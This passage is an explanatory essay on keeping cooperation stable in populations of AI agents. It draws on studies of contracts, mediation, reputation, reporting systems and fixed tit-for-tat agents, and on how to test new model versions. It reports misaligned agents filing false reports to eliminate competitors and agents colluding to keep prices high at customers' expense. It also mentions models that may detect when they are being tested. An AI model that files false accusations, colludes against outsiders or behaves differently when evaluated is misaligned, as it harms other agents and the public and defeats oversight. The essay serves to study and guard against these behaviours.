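A newcomer has less to learn if an outside institution removes the temptation to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several arrangements that can do this in theory. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in every combination. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

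Under mediation, an agent may hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. The mediator might cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of one that delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and both agents benefit if they both do it. Under a contract, agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. In the donation game, they could agree that a defector pays its partner 2 points. Defecting would then save an agent 1 point but lose it 2, so even an agent that knew nothing about its partner would do better by cooperating.

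For both arrangements, the agents wrote proposals and voted on which one to use. In the repetition condition, the same agents kept playing one another, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the reputation conditions, they changed partners and saw some of each new partner's history. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became a larger share of the population.

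| | Equal shares of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, including partners' earlier partners** | 23% | – |
| **Reputation, partner's own record only** | 32% | – |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

Selection raised cooperation by removing the models that handled the mechanisms badly. Without a mechanism, it lowered cooperation by removing the few cooperators. Tewolde and colleagues did not add models to the selected populations, but they measured how each of the six original models would do against them. GPT-4o, for example, would get 64% of the full-cooperation payoff under repetition, 37% under contracts and 25% under mediation. None of the six would earn more than the population average, so a single copy of any of them should fail to spread. This is weak evidence about a model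 outside the original six, because selection tends to produce this result among the models it started with.

Reputation is the arrangement that most resembles a changing population, and it did worst. Under it, agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. This is the reverse of entry dues, and it means an agent in such a population could gain by changing its name even after behaving well.

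Contracts need somebody to enforce payments, and mediation needs a mediator that everyone trusts. Agents also have to understand the arrangement. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which is largely why contracts did better before selection. A newcomer with the same weakness would lose points and might lower everyone else's scores. Agents may also choose not to use a mechanism, since Tewolde and colleagues point out that everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium.

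### Reports, and false reports

If nobody can enforce contracts, members can report those that break the rules. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* using three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each population were inclined to break the rules. In the main experiments, the researchers created this tendency by training a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three settings. They trained the other agents on good advice and secure code.

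At first, the system removed any reported agent. In the marketing and chatbot settings, it removed compliant agents almost as fast as rule-breakers, because the misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained them to do this. In the fishery their reports were mostly accurate, probably because an agent gains when the system removes another agent that is emptying the lake. When the researchers instead prompted agents to win at all costs, false reports ruined the fishery too, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

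Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check reports, and gave every agent a reliability score. If an agent has made v valid reports and f false ones, its score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

which starts at two thirds. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the system checks the accusation once that total reaches two thirds. A new agent's report is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a poor score needs support from others.

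An agent can abuse this version by mixing true reports with false ones. If it files two false reports for every true one, its score never falls below a third. The final version therefore gives each false report more weight than the one before. If the first three have weights of 3, 6 and 9, the score of an agent that files only false reports drops from 0.67 to 0.33, then 0.17, then 0.10.

The table compares how these rules performed against the specially trained misaligned agents. A score of 1 means the rule distinguished rule-breakers from compliant agents no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

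| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove anyone reported** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **Check each report first** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| **Check, and remove false reporters** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **Reliability scores** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| **Reliability scores with escalating penalties** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

At the same rate of correct removals, the best rule wrongly removed half as many agents as automatic removal. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. Removing false reporters outright worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance among the chatbots because compliant agents also make mistaken reports.

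Ye and Steinhardt leave changing populations to future work, and their design would let an agent whose score had fallen to 0.10 return under a new name with a score of 0.67. Starting new agents at a score of one third would make this less attractive, but it would also penalize honest newcomers, because the system would ignore a newcomer's first report unless another agent supported it.

Permanent removal is also harsh on newcomers that haven't yet learned the convention. In one of the GovSim fishery runs described earlier, a newcomer took too much in its first month, then took less after the residents talked to it. A system that removed it after an accurate report would have lost a member that was about to cooperate.

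### A reserve of agents that never change

The measures described so far restrain newcomers, but an operator can also add agents that support the convention. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, calculated the optimal number of such agents. In their model, ordinary agents on a network either cooperate or defect, and they tend to copy neighbours that earn more. The network also contains fixed agents, which never change their behaviour. One kind rewards cooperators and gives defectors nothing, much as tit for tat would, while a neutral kind gives nothing to anyone.

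In the main example, with 800 agents that each had four neighbours, cooperation peaked when 40% to 50% of the agents were fixed. According to the researchers' formula, cooperation among ordinary agents is about 42% without fixed agents and about 78% with the best share of fixed tit-for-tat agents. Even neutral fixed agents helped, because they reduced contact between cooperators and defectors. Too many fixed agents of either kind separated cooperators from one another and kept cooperation from spreading.

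For a network with four neighbours per agent and our usual b = 3 and c = 1, at least 11% of agents must be tit-for-tat agents, by the formula, before ordinary agents cooperate more than half the time. Neutral agents would have to make up a third of the network for the same result. The best share of tit-for-tat agents is about 45%, which would be a lot of agents to maintain.

A much smaller reserve might be enough if agents meet the same partners repeatedly. Fu and colleagues assume that ordinary agents can't retaliate, that new strategies are rare and that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. In the earlier model with tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and defection, cooperation recovers whenever more than 1/18 of a large population plays tit for tat. Six fixed tit-for-tat agents in every hundred would therefore guarantee that cooperation recovers, if the others can copy them.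 Payoffs could still fall sharply before the recovery.

During a version change, an operator could create such a reserve by keeping a few copies of the old model. The copies would have to still retaliate, and the operator could keep them only as long as the supplier supports that model.

### Testing a new version against the residents

An operator can avoid some of these problems by testing a new version before releasing it. Testers have to create off-path situations as well as compare the new version's payoffs with the residents', because an unconditional cooperator would pass a test based on payoffs alone. The table lists some of these situations, with totals for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

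| What the testers arrange | A worrying response | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The partner defects in every round | The new version keeps cooperating | The partner earns 30 and the new version loses 10 |
| The partner defects once, then cooperates | The new version never cooperates again | The pair earns 20 points in total instead of 40 |
| The new version defects once against its will, and its partner retaliates | It retaliates in turn | The two keep alternating and end with about 11 and 9 |
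| The partner never retaliates | The new version learns this and starts defecting | It will exploit residents that have stopped retaliating |
| A partner with a bad record returns under a new name | The new version trusts it more than a proven cooperator | Changing names becomes profitable |
| Many copies receive the same misleading message | They all misread it | A newcomer can exploit every copy |

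The number of trials depends on what the operator needs to know. In this game, defecting is worthwhile if the partner forgives more than 63% of defections. If the new version forgives no more than 8 defections out of 20, it is probably below that limit, because a version exactly at the limit would forgive so few only 3% of the time. The 20 trials should differ in wording, history length and timing, since otherwise they may amount to one trial repeated 20 times.

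Scripted partners reveal only the weaknesses that testers thought of. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much larger weaknesses in pricing algorithms by calculating the most profitable plan against each one. Nobody can calculate that plan exactly for a language model, but testers can train another agent to earn as much as possible from the new version and see how it does so. Limiting what information the new version responds to can make it more predictable, but an agent that ignores its partner's moves can't retaliate.

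Results also depend on the mixture of agents. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' simulations, the Qwen model earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but the second-lowest after selection had changed their shares. Operators should therefore test a new version both in the population it will join and in the population that would exist if it succeeded. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as models are added. A seventh model would add 13 pairings in a game with two distinct roles and 127 combinations in a game with three.

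Even a careful test may miss behaviour that appears only in real use, particularly if the model can detect the test. Staged release helps partly because testing continues after deployment.

### When the convention ought to change

The mechanisms that protect a convention from newcomers can also protect a bad convention. For example, sellers that keep prices high could agree on a contract requiring any seller that cuts its price to compensate the others. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use their mechanisms this way, cooperating at the expense of everyone else. Reporting systems carry the same risk if the group writes its own rules. Ye and Steinhardt took their rules from outside the group, adapting Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. If the sellers had written the rules, a price cut would be a violation, and even a perfectly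 accurate reporting system would remove the one seller that was helping customers. Operators therefore need to measure how a convention affects people outside the group before defending it.

Measures that work well can also keep out a better convention. In the earlier coordination game, the payoff is 3 under the high convention and 2 under the low one. If the residents follow the low convention and an operator replaces 10% of them with a version that follows the high one, the new version averages 0.3 and the remaining residents average 1.8. An operator that stops a release whenever the new version earns less than the residents will reject this one, even though everyone would earn 3 if the whole population switched.

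The same score comparison correctly stopped the version that always defects, so the operator needs another test to tell that version from the one that follows the high convention. The operator can let copies of the new version play among themselves. Copies of the defector earn nothing, less than the 20 that residents earned before the release. Copies that follow the high convention earn 3, more than the residents' 2.

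If the new version passes this test and does not harm outsiders, the operator could build it up in a separate group, since releasing it a few copies at a time is the wrong approach. As in Weber's experiments, a few informed newcomers would join this group at each step. The operator could merge the groups once the new version would make up at least 41% of the combined population, which is enough for the residents to switch too.
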